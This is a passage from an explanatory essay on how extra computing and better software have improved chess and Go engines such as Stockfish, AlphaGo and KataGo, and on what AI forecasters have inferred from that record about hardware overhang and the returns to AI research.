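The gain from extra computing also shrinks in Go. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly varied the number of playouts per move in their program Pachi. They rated it by its games against a different program, because self-play exaggerates gains. Grace reproduces their graph, in which successive doublings add fewer and fewer rating points. Pachi gained less from extra computing when it ran on a cluster of computers without fast shared memory.

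Don Dailey's 2008 study compared MoGo, then one of the best programs, with the much weaker FatMan. FatMan needed 1,024 playouts a move to match MoGo with 64. From there, each doubling of playouts added roughly 100 Elo points to either program, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace puts the gain from a sixfold increase around the middle of the range at 260 points, which is also about 100 per doubling.

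Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper on AlphaGo rated the program on different amounts of hardware, at two seconds a move:

| Processors | Graphics cards | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second graphics card added 557 points, probably because a single card couldn't evaluate positions fast enough to keep up with the search. Going from 8 cards to 280 added 278 points, or 54 per doubling. This figure reflects both the shrinking value of extra search and the overhead of coordinating many computers. The overhead must have been considerable, because AlphaGo gained only 47 points when it moved from one machine to a network with eight times as many cards.

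### Why the gain shrinks

The exponential growth of the search tree explains why strength rises with the logarithm of computing power, but not why the gain from each doubling shrinks. If each ply multiplies the work by 6, a doubling always adds about 0.4 of a ply, whether the search is 5 plies deep or 15. The gain per doubling would therefore stay constant if every ply were worth the same number of Elo points.

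In modern engines, each doubling adds more depth as the search gets deeper. *Useful data* lists how many nodes Stockfish 17 searched to reach each depth from the starting position. Each doubling added about 1.3 plies between depths 10 and 20, and about 3 between depths 20 and 30. Since the Elo gain per doubling still shrinks, each extra ply must add less Elo at greater depths.

Experimenters have tested whether the gain shrinks because deeper searches seldom change the engine's choice of move. They had programs search the same positions to increasing depths and counted how often a new best move appeared. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran Crafty on 347 positions and found that, between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply still changed the chosen move 15% to 17% of the time. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his own program, DarkThought, in searches of up to 16 plies. If these results hold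 for other programs, the later changes must improve play less, perhaps because the engine is choosing between two almost equally good moves.

Guid and Bratko (2007) ran a similar experiment on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, using Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the decline depended on the value of the position and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, so the curve may differ between engines.

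Andreas Junghanns, Jonathan Schaeffer and their colleagues argued in 1997 that long games and frequent mistakes had hidden the shrinking gain from deeper search in the early self-play matches. If a program makes a serious mistake on 4% of its moves, for example, it gets through a 65-move game without one only 7% of the time. If deeper search keeps halving the error rate, that figure rises to 27%, 52%, 72% and 85%. Each halving removes half as many mistakes as the one before, but the first three improve the chance of a clean game by similar amounts. Heinz thought their evidence wouldn't survive a rigorous statistical test, though his own results later confirmed the decline.

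Draws are the remaining explanation in chess. As both sides make fewer mistakes, more games end in draws, and each draw pulls the score towards 50%. In Heinz's matches, the copy that searched deeper lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but many of its wins turned into draws as depth increased. Its ratio of wins to losses fell from 4.2 to 3.0. With draws excluded, those ratios correspond to gaps of 250 and 191 Elo points, a drop of 24%. The measured gain fell by 47%, so draws seem to account for about half of the decline.

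The gain from each doubling also shrinks in Go, even though White's compensation for moving second normally includes half a point, which makes draws impossible. In a Monte Carlo program, quadrupling the number of playouts only halves the random error in the average result, so each doubling removes less error than the last. Extra playouts also can't fix a systematic mistake, such as always misplaying the same kind of group.

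### Lopsided openings

If draws hide part of the gain in chess, openings that produce fewer draws should reveal it. *Useful data* gives enough detail to test this with the matches in which Stockfish 14 had up to eight times as much time as Stockfish 17. It reports results for ordinary and lopsided openings, and it also gives a rating that ignores evenly split pairs of games. The two games from each opening make up a pair, and the rating is

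100 × log10((2a + b) / (2c + d))

where a is the number of pairs an engine wins 2–0, b the number it wins 1½–½, and c and d are the numbers it loses by the same scores. The 1–1 pairs drop out. These points are on a different scale from Elo, so only comparisons within each column of the next table are meaningful. The figures are averages over three doublings of Stockfish 14's time.

| Games | Openings | Elo per doubling | Pair rating per doubling |
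|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Ordinary | 41 | 64 |
| Short | Lopsided | 61 | 67 |
| Six times as long | Ordinary | 21 | 52 |
| Six times as long | Lopsided | 39 | 57 |

With ordinary openings, the Elo gain from each doubling falls by about half between the short and the longer games. With lopsided openings it falls by about a third, and the gain in pair rating falls by less than a fifth with either kind of opening. Most of the decline over this range therefore comes from the way Elo counts draws and evenly split pairs. A smaller part remains, as one would expect from Go.

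The same effect makes some software improvements look small. According to the Stockfish 18 release notes, the new version gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 but won four times as many game pairs as it lost.

However, longer games don't always shrink the gap between engines. *Useful data* gives Stockfish 8's lead over Stockfish 7 as 96 Elo points in short games and 100 in longer ones, and Stockfish 9's lead over Stockfish 8 as 58 and 69. Each comparison used 40,000 games. Draws can hide an improvement, but an improvement may also work better when the engine has more time.

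### Which curve fits

Extrapolating requires a formula for how strength depends on computing power. If strength depends on the logarithm of computing power, every doubling adds the same number of points. If it depends on the logarithm of the logarithm, the gain falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of doublings so far, but the total still grows without limit. If strength levels off, the gains shrink fast enough for the total to approach a ceiling. In the simplest case, each gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

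Houdini's gains fit this last pattern well. If each gain is 87% of the one before, every calculated gain is within 16 points of the measured one. A double-logarithmic curve that matches Houdini's first and last gains is too low in the middle, where it gives 125 points instead of 156. If the 87% pattern continued forever, Houdini would gain about 550 more points in total.

Komodo's results show how much the choice of curve affects predictions. A participant called Ajedrecista fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to them. The table compares its predictions for eight more doublings with those of three other curves. The double-logarithmic and fixed-fraction curves match the first and last measured gains.

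| Curve | Points for the eight doublings already measured | Points for the next eight |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 766 | |
| Logarithmic, at the latest gain of 51 | 408 | 408 |
| Double-logarithmic | 674 | 295 |
| Fixed fraction of 86% | 726 | 222 |
| Gompertz | 785 | 78 |

The Gompertz curve comes closest to the measured total, but its ceiling is arbitrary. Ajedrecista's first version had no ceiling and overestimated the total by 195 points, so he added one by averaging the ceilings that would have fitted each measurement. He also ignored the margins of error. The data are good evidence that Komodo's gains shrink, but not that they approach zero.

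Laskos had predicted that Komodo would stop gaining from extra time, and would draw every game against itself, at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800. In 2020 another participant pointed out that Stockfish 12 had reached about 3700 on eight processors. Laskos then withdrew his general claims about the gain from doubling, because that gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. He no longer believed in a fixed maximum rating, even for perfect play. A perfect player that set traps could keep beating imperfect engines, while one that played any move that kept the draw might be rated lower than those engines.

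## How to count the computing used to train and test engines

The gain from each doubling is for doubling search compute, the computing an engine does during a game. But developers also used computers to produce much of a modern engine's software, by training its neural network and choosing its search settings through millions of test games.

One way to count the computing used for training and testing is to treat the network as part of the program. If a new engine beats an old one on the same machine, the improvement is algorithmic, however much computing went into producing it. Fixed-hardware rating lists use this method, as do the experiments that attribute half or more of the progress in chess to software. The alternative is to attribute to hardware any improvement that older machines could not have produced. Gains from today's networks would then count as hardware progress, because someone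 in 1995 who knew all of today's methods would still have lacked the computers to train them.

Christiano leaned towards the alternative in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He asked testers to leave out opening libraries, endgame tables and learned evaluation rules if producing them took more computing than the old engine's developers had available, or at least to measure their effect. Otherwise, he thought, the experiment could greatly overstate what human research achieves. hippke replied that opening libraries and endgame tables make little difference. That is probably true, but learned evaluation matters much more, especially in Go.

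### AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind's Go programs needed less and less hardware to play.

| Program | Hardware in matches | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards | 50 graphics cards for about four weeks |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs across many machines | Several months |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs in one machine | About a month |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs in one machine | 3 days, or 40 days for the strongest version |
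| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores | 5,016 TPUs for 13 days |

The figures for AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero come from Silver and colleagues, and the figure of four TPUs for AlphaGo Master comes from the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, though it played on a twelfth as many TPUs. If only the playing hardware counts, better software added more than 1,446 points, because it also made up for the smaller number of TPUs.

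The training figures are less complete. DeepMind's 2016 paper describes three weeks of training on human games, a day of self-play and a week for the value network, all on 50 graphics cards. These figures leave out the computing used to generate the value network's training games. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind published how long the training took but not how many machines played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that number. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, that would take 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs at four per machine. The estimate assumes that the training machines were like the one DeepMind used in matches.

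DeepMind published two very different figures for how long AlphaZero trained on Go. The 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gives 34 hours. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published a year later, gives 13 days, as does DeepMind's own announcement. In both versions, 5,000 TPUs played the games and training took 700,000 steps, so self-play used 19 TPU-years according to the preprint and 178 according to the final version. DeepMind probably trained the program again with more games per step, because the 13-day run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 steps and the 34-hour run after 165,000. Chess took nine hours in both versions, or about 5 TPU-years.

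### AlphaZero's saving over AlphaGo Zero

If a new method reaches an old result with less training compute, the saving is algorithmic progress by either way of counting. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, looked for such savings in several fields. They estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level in Go with an eighth of the compute, about a year later. They started from an earlier OpenAI estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so the saving is

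4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9

This estimate may combine the computing used for one version of AlphaGo Zero with the strength of another. Both AlphaZero papers compare AlphaZero's progress with the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days. That version played 4.9 million games with 1,600 playouts a move. By the preprint's figures, AlphaZero had played about 11.7 million games with 800 playouts a move when it caught up. If the games were equally long, AlphaZero had used 1.2 times as many playouts as AlphaGo Zero on a network of the same size, so it had saved no computing.

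The version that trained for 40 days played 29 million games, with 2.8 times as many playouts as AlphaZero's whole run and a network twice as deep. That comes much closer to the factor of 4.4, so OpenAI's estimate probably refers to the 40-day version. The longer training time in the final AlphaZero paper makes a large saving even less likely. AlphaGo Zero had also benefited from rotating and reflecting the board to get eight training positions from each one, which AlphaZero did not do.

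Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go figure reflects one research group over a short period, and they lacked enough information to compare AlphaZero with AlphaGo Lee. Their method also counts only the final training run, not the earlier experiments.

They suspect the largest algorithmic gains happen before anyone first reaches a result. For example, they think scaling up DQN, an earlier method for learning to play video games, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's level. Nobody has tried it, so the number is a guess. But if it is roughly right, hardware alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's networks, because the hardware of 2016 would not have been enough without the new methods.

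### KataGo's cheaper training

KataGo provides much better evidence of training with less computing. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 graphics cards for about two weeks. KataGo passed ELF's level after 19 days on fewer than 30 cards of the same type. ELF therefore used 74 card-years, about 50 times KataGo's 1.4. (Wu puts AlphaZero's training at 41 TPU-years, equivalent to three days on 5,000 TPUs, which matches neither of DeepMind's accounts.) To check KataGo's strength, Wu ran three matches of 400 games against ELF, and KataGo won them with scores of 60% to 64%.

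One of Wu's techniques varies the number of playouts from turn to turn. Each game gives the network only one result from which to learn who is winning, so many quick games are best for this. Learning which moves to suggest takes deeper searches, which make the games slow. At first, KataGo searched 600 playouts on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the deeper searches. This averages 225 playouts a turn, so KataGo could play 2.7 games with the computing that one game would need at a constant 600.

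Another technique makes the program explore unusual moves enough to judge them, then removes the failures from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to suggest them. Wu also gave the network summaries of the whole board, since its usual calculations work outwards from small neighbourhoods. He had it predict the opponent's reply, the final score and the owner of each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership predictions reveal where the mistake was, which the result alone can't. He also supplied some Go knowledge directly, such as how close each group is to capture.

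To measure what each technique contributed, Wu trained the program for two days without it. He then rated the resulting networks in about 147,000 games.

| Technique removed | Rating after two days | Factor by which training time rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | |
| Varying the number of playouts | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Fair trials for unusual moves | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Whole-board summaries | 1,153 | 1.60 |
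| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific knowledge | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the two-day runs were too short, because several techniques were still growing more useful when he stopped. He attributes some of the remaining difference to how the developers built their systems. ELF may also have been an inefficient baseline, since KataGo was only about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, another copy of AlphaZero. That comparison is also rough, because Leela Zero's larger network inflated its ratings, while bugs slowed its early training.

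Even a tenfold saving in computing is large for the two years after AlphaGo Zero. It is strong evidence against the view of a commenter on Christiano's post, who argued that because the algorithms were old, the improvement from neural networks came mainly from new hardware.

Developers then used the saved computing to train stronger networks. KataGo's first long training run took 513 days of graphics-card time. By 2022, training its latest networks had taken more than 15,000 days in total, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), nearly 30 times as much. Volunteers have continued the training since then, so the total in 2026 is higher.

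### KataGo without a search

The same commenter on Christiano's post claimed that KataGo plays at 5 dan on an online server using one processor core and one playout per move, and that old engines couldn't reach this rank even on large clusters. With one playout, the program plays the move its network rates highest.

The first half of the claim is plausible, though the commenter didn't link to any games or ratings. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search at 3,055 points, only 89 below AlphaGo Fan. The second half looks wrong if "old" includes the Monte Carlo programs. In 2012 Zen received a four-stone handicap and beat a professional 9 dan, which puts it slightly above 5 dan on the European scale.

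If the first half is right, a home computer from the mid-1990s was nearly fast enough to play strong amateur Go. KataGo's 2019 network needs about 8.5 billion multiplications to evaluate one position. Such a computer could reasonably do 20 million a second, so one evaluation would have taken about seven minutes. The network would also have needed more memory than most home computers had, but larger machines could have held it. The best Go program of 1995 was probably between 8 and 22 kyu.

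Training, though, would have been impractical. KataGo reached roughly professional strength, with search, after the equivalent of 2.5 billion such evaluations. At seven minutes each, these would take one home computer over 30,000 years, and ten thousand working together more than three years. The same rank can therefore count as almost pure software progress by the first way of counting, and as progress that only later hardware made possible by the other.

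### An exchange rate from Hex

Training compute and search compute can replace each other to some extent. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one replaces the other in Hex, a two-player game in which each player tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. He rated the snapshots by having them play about 700 million games.

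In the middle of the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. The gain stayed roughly constant until the networks came close to perfect play. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 node to 512. He found that with ten times as much training compute, a player could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search compute. A player searching 512 nodes could therefore search only 34 after one tenfold increase in training and two or three after another, down to the minimum of one node.

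This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less computing than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

However, training happens once, while a program must search at every move. Suppose the original training took as much computing as searching a million moves. Ten times as much training would add nine million moves' worth of computing, but each later search would need only one-fifteenth as much, so the total would be lower after about 9.6 million moves. An engine with many users passes that point quickly. Players choosing an engine therefore have a good reason to ignore its training compute, but that reason doesn't apply to someone asking whether the engine could have existed earlier.

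Jones's rate may not hold elsewhere. His largest board has 81 cells, and a network can learn to play perfectly on it in under three hours on one graphics card, so mastering it is far easier than mastering chess or full-board Go.

### Stockfish's small network

In chess, it can be unclear whether two engines played on equal hardware. Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against Stockfish in 1,000 games, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 52 Elo points. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Measured by positions searched, AlphaZero used a thousandth of the computing. But it ran on four TPUs as well as 44 processor cores, while Stockfish had only the cores and could not have used the TPUs.

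Stockfish's own network avoids this problem because it runs on ordinary processors. The version in Stockfish 12 has about 41,000 inputs, one for every combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. At most 30 are on at a time. Each input has 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that are on. Calculating this sum from scratch takes up to 7,680 additions for each side. After an ordinary move, the engine subtracts one set of weights and adds another, which takes only 512 additions and subtractions. If a king moves, every input for that side changes and the engine has to calculate the sum from scratch. The remaining layers are small enough to recalculate each time.

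The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, which take up 21 MB at two bytes each. Many home computers in 1995 had only 8 or 16 MB of memory. Later releases use larger networks.

Stockfish's developers trained its early networks on positions that Stockfish had scored with a short search, using its old hand-written evaluation. Since 2021 they have also used positions from games that Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero) played against itself. Volunteers generated hundreds of millions of such games on their own graphics cards, following AlphaZero's method. A full account of Stockfish's training compute would therefore have to include much of Lc0's, but that compute also trained Lc0, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the two engines.

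### Testing as an input of computing

Stockfish's developers also rely on Fishtest, a system that has run on computer time donated by volunteers since 2013. A programmer submits a change, and Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one. As results come in, it calculates how much more likely they would be if the change gained, say, two Elo points than if it gained nothing. The change passes if this ratio reaches 19 to 1 and fails if it falls to 1 to 19. These limits keep the chance of passing a change that gains nothing, or rejecting one that gains two points, to about 5% each. A change that passes in fast games usually has to pass again in slower ones.

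Small gains take many games to detect. If 60% of games are draws, a change that adds two Elo points needs about 64,000 games on average to pass, and a change that adds nothing needs about as many to fail. A change that adds one point takes the longest, over 100,000 games, because the results favour neither passing nor failing. With a time limit of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, a single processor core takes about three weeks to play 64,000 games. By the early 2020s the volunteers' machines had played billions of games and contributed thousands of years of processor time.

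A 75 MHz Pentium runs Stockfish about 240 times slower than a core of hippke's rented server, so it would need about 15 years to play the same 64,000 games with as many nodes per move. Programmers in the 1990s therefore couldn't have found two-point improvements this way. But the number of games needed falls with the square of the gain, so a 20-point change needs only about 640, which the Pentium could play in under two months, or sooner with shallower searches. Lack of testing power is therefore a better explanation for why nobody collected small gains in the 1990s than for why nobody found the large ones.

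*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) discusses this problem for software in general, with Stockfish as one example. Relating software progress to the number of researchers may give them too much credit, because it can miss the growth in computing used for experiments.

Even engines without neural networks, such as Stockfish 8, can depend on large amounts of testing. Its developers had used Fishtest for three years to choose its evaluation weights and search rules, so hippke's estimate that it could have matched Kasparov on a 1990s home computer does not measure the effect of ideas alone. A programmer of the time with a full description of the methods, but without the numbers chosen through Fishtest, would have produced a weaker engine.

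### Leela on old computers

Networks trained on modern machines can run on old ones, though Lc0 needed twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 Elo on a Pentium. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that when computing was plentiful, Lc0 gained slightly more from each increase than Stockfish did. hippke suspected that neural networks might typically do poorly on slow machines, because a network needs a minimum amount of memory however long it runs. Older 32-bit processors can't address more than 4 GB, which rules out the largest networks.

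A factor of two is small compared with the difference in training. Lc0's rating of 3000 on the Pentium is far above anything a home computer achieved in the 1990s, even allowing for differences between rating lists. The engine's search method and network design would have been useful to a programmer of that time, but the trained weights would have been far more useful, and they are the part that no programmer could have worked out.

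### The effect on hardware's share

For recent chess engines, the choice of counting method moderately changes hardware's share of the gains. On CCRL's ratings, software supplied 379 of the 568 points (67%) in hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. If neural evaluation added 42 points, as it did for Booot, counting them as hardware lowers software's share to 59%. If it added 100 points, the share falls to 49%. Counting Fishtest's contribution as hardware would lower it further, but nobody has measured how much of the gain depended on that testing.

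In Go, nearly all the progress since 2015 came with trained networks. Crediting those networks to hardware would move almost all of that progress from software to hardware, including Wu's reductions in the computing needed for training.

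## What forecasters of AI have inferred from the two games

Few fields have decades of data on how better software and faster computers combine, so AI forecasters have turned to chess and Go. They have used the two records to judge how much a late discovery could gain from existing computers, whether AI systems could keep improving their own software, and how fast and smoothly AI is likely to progress.

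### Hardware overhang

If researchers find a much better AI algorithm after fast computers have become common, they could immediately run it on all those machines. AI would then improve suddenly instead of at the pace of chip production. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes one way this could happen, in which an AI system takes enormous computing power to create but little to run. AlphaZero fits this description, since the TPUs that trained it could have run over 1,250 copies of it.

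hippke used chess to estimate the size of such an overhang. The slowed-down Stockfish 8 was about ten years ahead of the PC engines of the 1990s, which hippke equates to two to three orders of magnitude in computing (a factor of 100 to 1,000). hippke concluded that future algorithms will probably use today's hardware better by a similar factor.

hippke guessed that the saving would stay below three orders of magnitude even with engines newer than Stockfish 8, since no algorithm can achieve much on a very slow machine. Neural engines have trouble on old computers, which suggests that if future AI depends on a new kind of chip, existing computers won't help and the overhang will be small until manufacturers have built enough of the new chips. hippke tested only chess, and expected many other problems to run into limits of memory or response time.

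Stockfish 8's ten-year lead is the sum of two decades of improvements, most of them small. It would have produced a sudden gain only if somebody had found most of them at once. The largest single steps in chess and Go were Rybka 3, worth less than two years of ordinary progress, and AlphaGo, worth about five. Chess is therefore good evidence that better software could get more out of existing computers, but much weaker evidence that people will discover how to write it all at once.

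Knowing KataGo's method in 1995 would not have been enough to exploit the overhang in Go, because the computers of the time could not have trained its network, though they could nearly have run it.

### Returns to research effort

An overhang is a one-off gain, but forecasters also want to know whether gains could sustain themselves once AI systems do AI research. Better software would then produce more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems might improve dramatically through software alone, on existing chips. This would answer the common objection that building better chips takes too long for such a loop to run quickly. The loop could still slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than research capacity grows.

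Erdil and colleagues estimated the balance between these effects with an equation from growth economics:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, a program needs half as much computing for the same performance. The left side is the growth rate of A. E is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any given time. The returns to research effort are

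r = λ/β

If effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1. For any r above 1, the equation gives infinite progress in finite time, so it must stop applying at some point.

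Stockfish has unusually detailed data for estimating r. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of its rating between 2013 and 2024 and converted the Elo gains into computing. They counted a gain of D points as multiplying A by

e^(D / 142.987)

which makes 99 points equivalent to a doubling of computing. For effort, they used the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. They then fitted a version of the equation that includes random variation and sudden jumps, because neural evaluation had caused a jump in 2020.

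They estimated λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. By these figures, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and doubling the efficiency of the software slows it by 28%. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from the research organisation where the three worked, calls the result weak evidence against "foom", meaning runaway acceleration. The estimate of r is only a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1.

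If r were slightly below 1, progress would slow gradually. With these values of λ and β, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last. After ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient and still improving at 56% of the original rate.

A simpler method divides the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%), which gives a very different r of 2.4. This method works if effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for long enough that the relationship between them is stable. Erdil and colleagues consider it misleading for Stockfish.

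### An error in the gain per doubling

The estimate of r depends heavily on the assumption that 99 Elo points are worth one doubling. If a doubling is really worth only half as many points, then every Elo gain represents twice as many doublings, and the logarithm of A grows twice as fast. The history of ratings and tests hasn't changed, so λ stays the same, but β has to be half as large to fit it. That makes r twice as large. In general, if the true gain is g points per doubling,

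r = 0.825 × 99.1 / g

| Elo points per doubling | Efficiency gain credited for 500 points | r |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 times | 0.55 |
| 99 | 33 times | 0.83 |
| 82 | 68 times | 1.00 |
| 70 | 141 times | 1.17 |
| 50 | 1,024 times | 1.64 |

Measured gains for modern engines cover this whole range and fall as games get longer. The value Erdil and colleagues used is close to Stockfish's gain in fairly fast games, but a match with longer games gave only 73. Whether r is above or below the threshold can therefore depend on the length of the games.

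Matches between Stockfish versions suggest that 99 Elo points per doubling of compute is too high for recent years. The formula converts Stockfish 17's lead of 164 points over Stockfish 14 in the longer games to an efficiency gain of 3.1 times. But Stockfish 14 was still behind with eight times as much time, so the real gain was more than eightfold. If the formula undervalued all of Stockfish's progress to the same extent, r would be at least 1.5.

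That probably goes too far, because older versions gain more from extra time. Allowing for this in the conversion would lower the estimate of early progress and raise that of recent progress. Ideas would then seem to be getting harder to find at a slower rate, and the estimate of r would rise. The published standard error does not include any of this uncertainty. Stockfish's record is compatible with r above or below 1.

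### Tests as a measure of effort

Erdil and colleagues found some evidence that testing speeds up progress. If the number of tests had no effect, a relationship as strong as the one they observed would be unlikely (p = 0.004). They also fitted their model to the first 80% of the data, and it predicted the rest slightly better than a model that ignored the tests.

However, they admit an endogeneity problem, because the number of tests may itself depend on progress. Programmers may submit more tests when they see promising ideas, as they might have done after neural evaluation arrived. Busy periods would then coincide with rapid progress even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If programmers instead work harder when progress stalls, the estimate would be too low.

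Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changes the amount of effort and affects progress only through that change. A volunteer who lends Fishtest many computers for unrelated reasons might provide one. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find an instrument with enough data.

The number of tests also combines two inputs, programmers' ideas and donated computing. The r = 1 threshold rests on the assumption that better software multiplies the whole research effort. On Fishtest, a more efficient engine doesn't reduce the computing needed for testing, because the games have fixed time limits. Epoch AI similarly argues that the simple model overstates the chance of runaway progress in AI if experiments need a lot of computing and better software doesn't reduce that need.

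### Yudkowsky and the speed of progress

Chess entered this debate before the Stockfish estimate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI system would gain by putting its abilities into improving itself, and listed the progress of chess programs among the disputed evidence. He illustrated the question with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it leads to more than one.

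He presented the case for dying out as one of several positions. Many problems take exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, as chess does when strength is measured in Elo. If w units of work produce an improvement of log(w), reinvesting the improvement achieves almost nothing. For example, a million units produce an improvement of 13.8, and adding that to the million barely changes the result.

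The opposing argument starts from human evolution, which didn't need exponentially more time for each major gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains, as an AI system could. Yudkowsky thought the way to make progress on the debate was to state each side's assumptions as growth curves and test them against history. Later that year his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released Grace's survey and, in its announcement, gave this debate as the reason for collecting the data.

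In a series of blog posts, CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, used chess to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Engine ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, and CITP concluded that exponential growth in computing power and in the performance of algorithms had produced "merely linear improvement".

That conclusion depends on measuring output in Elo. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, a steady gain of 50 points a year multiplies the ratio of an engine's expected score to a fixed opponent's by 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth. Erdil and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a series, its logarithm or its exponential is the right measure of efficiency. Nobody knows which scale would matter for AI research, so we can't tell from the straight line in the chess record how much an AI system would gain from improving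 itself.

Chess came up again in the discussion of Yudkowsky's later essay on biology-inspired timelines, which criticised forecasts that date advanced AI by comparing computers with brains or evolution. Christiano used his comparison of Fritz and Stockfish 8 to consider an imaginary team that took twenty years of progress in chess programming back to 1995. The team would need a fiftieth of the computing power, a saving equal to about eleven years of hardware progress if computers double in power every two years. A competitor with fifty times the budget could have matched even this large lead.

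Christiano noted that the factor would be far larger in a comparison with Deep Blue. By hippke's measurements, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 90,000 positions a move to play at roughly Deep Blue's level, while Deep Blue could search 36 billion, 400,000 times as many. The difference in cost was smaller, because Deep Blue's special chips made each position cheap to search. Still, estimates of what a team with future software could achieve evidently depend heavily on which machine it has to beat.

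The records contain some evidence both for and against smooth progress. MIRI's announcement describes chess progress as smooth on the scale of years from the 1960s until about 2008, and SSDF's change of computers explains part of the jump that year. AlphaGo's break from trend and Stockfish's adoption of neural evaluation are evidence against smoothness. When Erdil and colleagues simulated Stockfish's history with their fitted model, jumps as large as the one in 2020 were uncommon, even though the model allowed for them.

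People who expect gradual change can often find a finer timescale, or a company's internal measure, on which a jump looks continuous. AlphaGo's strength may well have risen smoothly inside DeepMind, but that would have been little help to an outside forecaster who could see only the published programs.

### How far chess resembles AI research

Chess has fixed rules and an exact score, so one number can describe an engine's progress fairly well. Progress in software generally is harder to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that an improvement may save more computing in large applications than in small ones, or help with some problems and not others. New AI systems can also do things that earlier ones couldn't. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it is unclear how to weigh these new abilities against doing old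 tasks more cheaply.

Testing is also much easier in chess, where Fishtest can detect tiny improvements by running many quick games. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at full scale. AI researchers therefore can't accumulate small, reliable gains as easily as chess programmers can. The difference is smaller for AI that does programming or mathematics, because a computer can often check its answers quickly.

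If chess has a ceiling, it would bias the estimate of r in the other direction. Elo gains would shrink near perfect play even if programmers were finding improvements as easily as before. The shrinking gains would look like ideas running out, which would raise the estimate of β and lower that of r. A field further from its limits might have higher returns.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four other kinds of software as well:

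| Field | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
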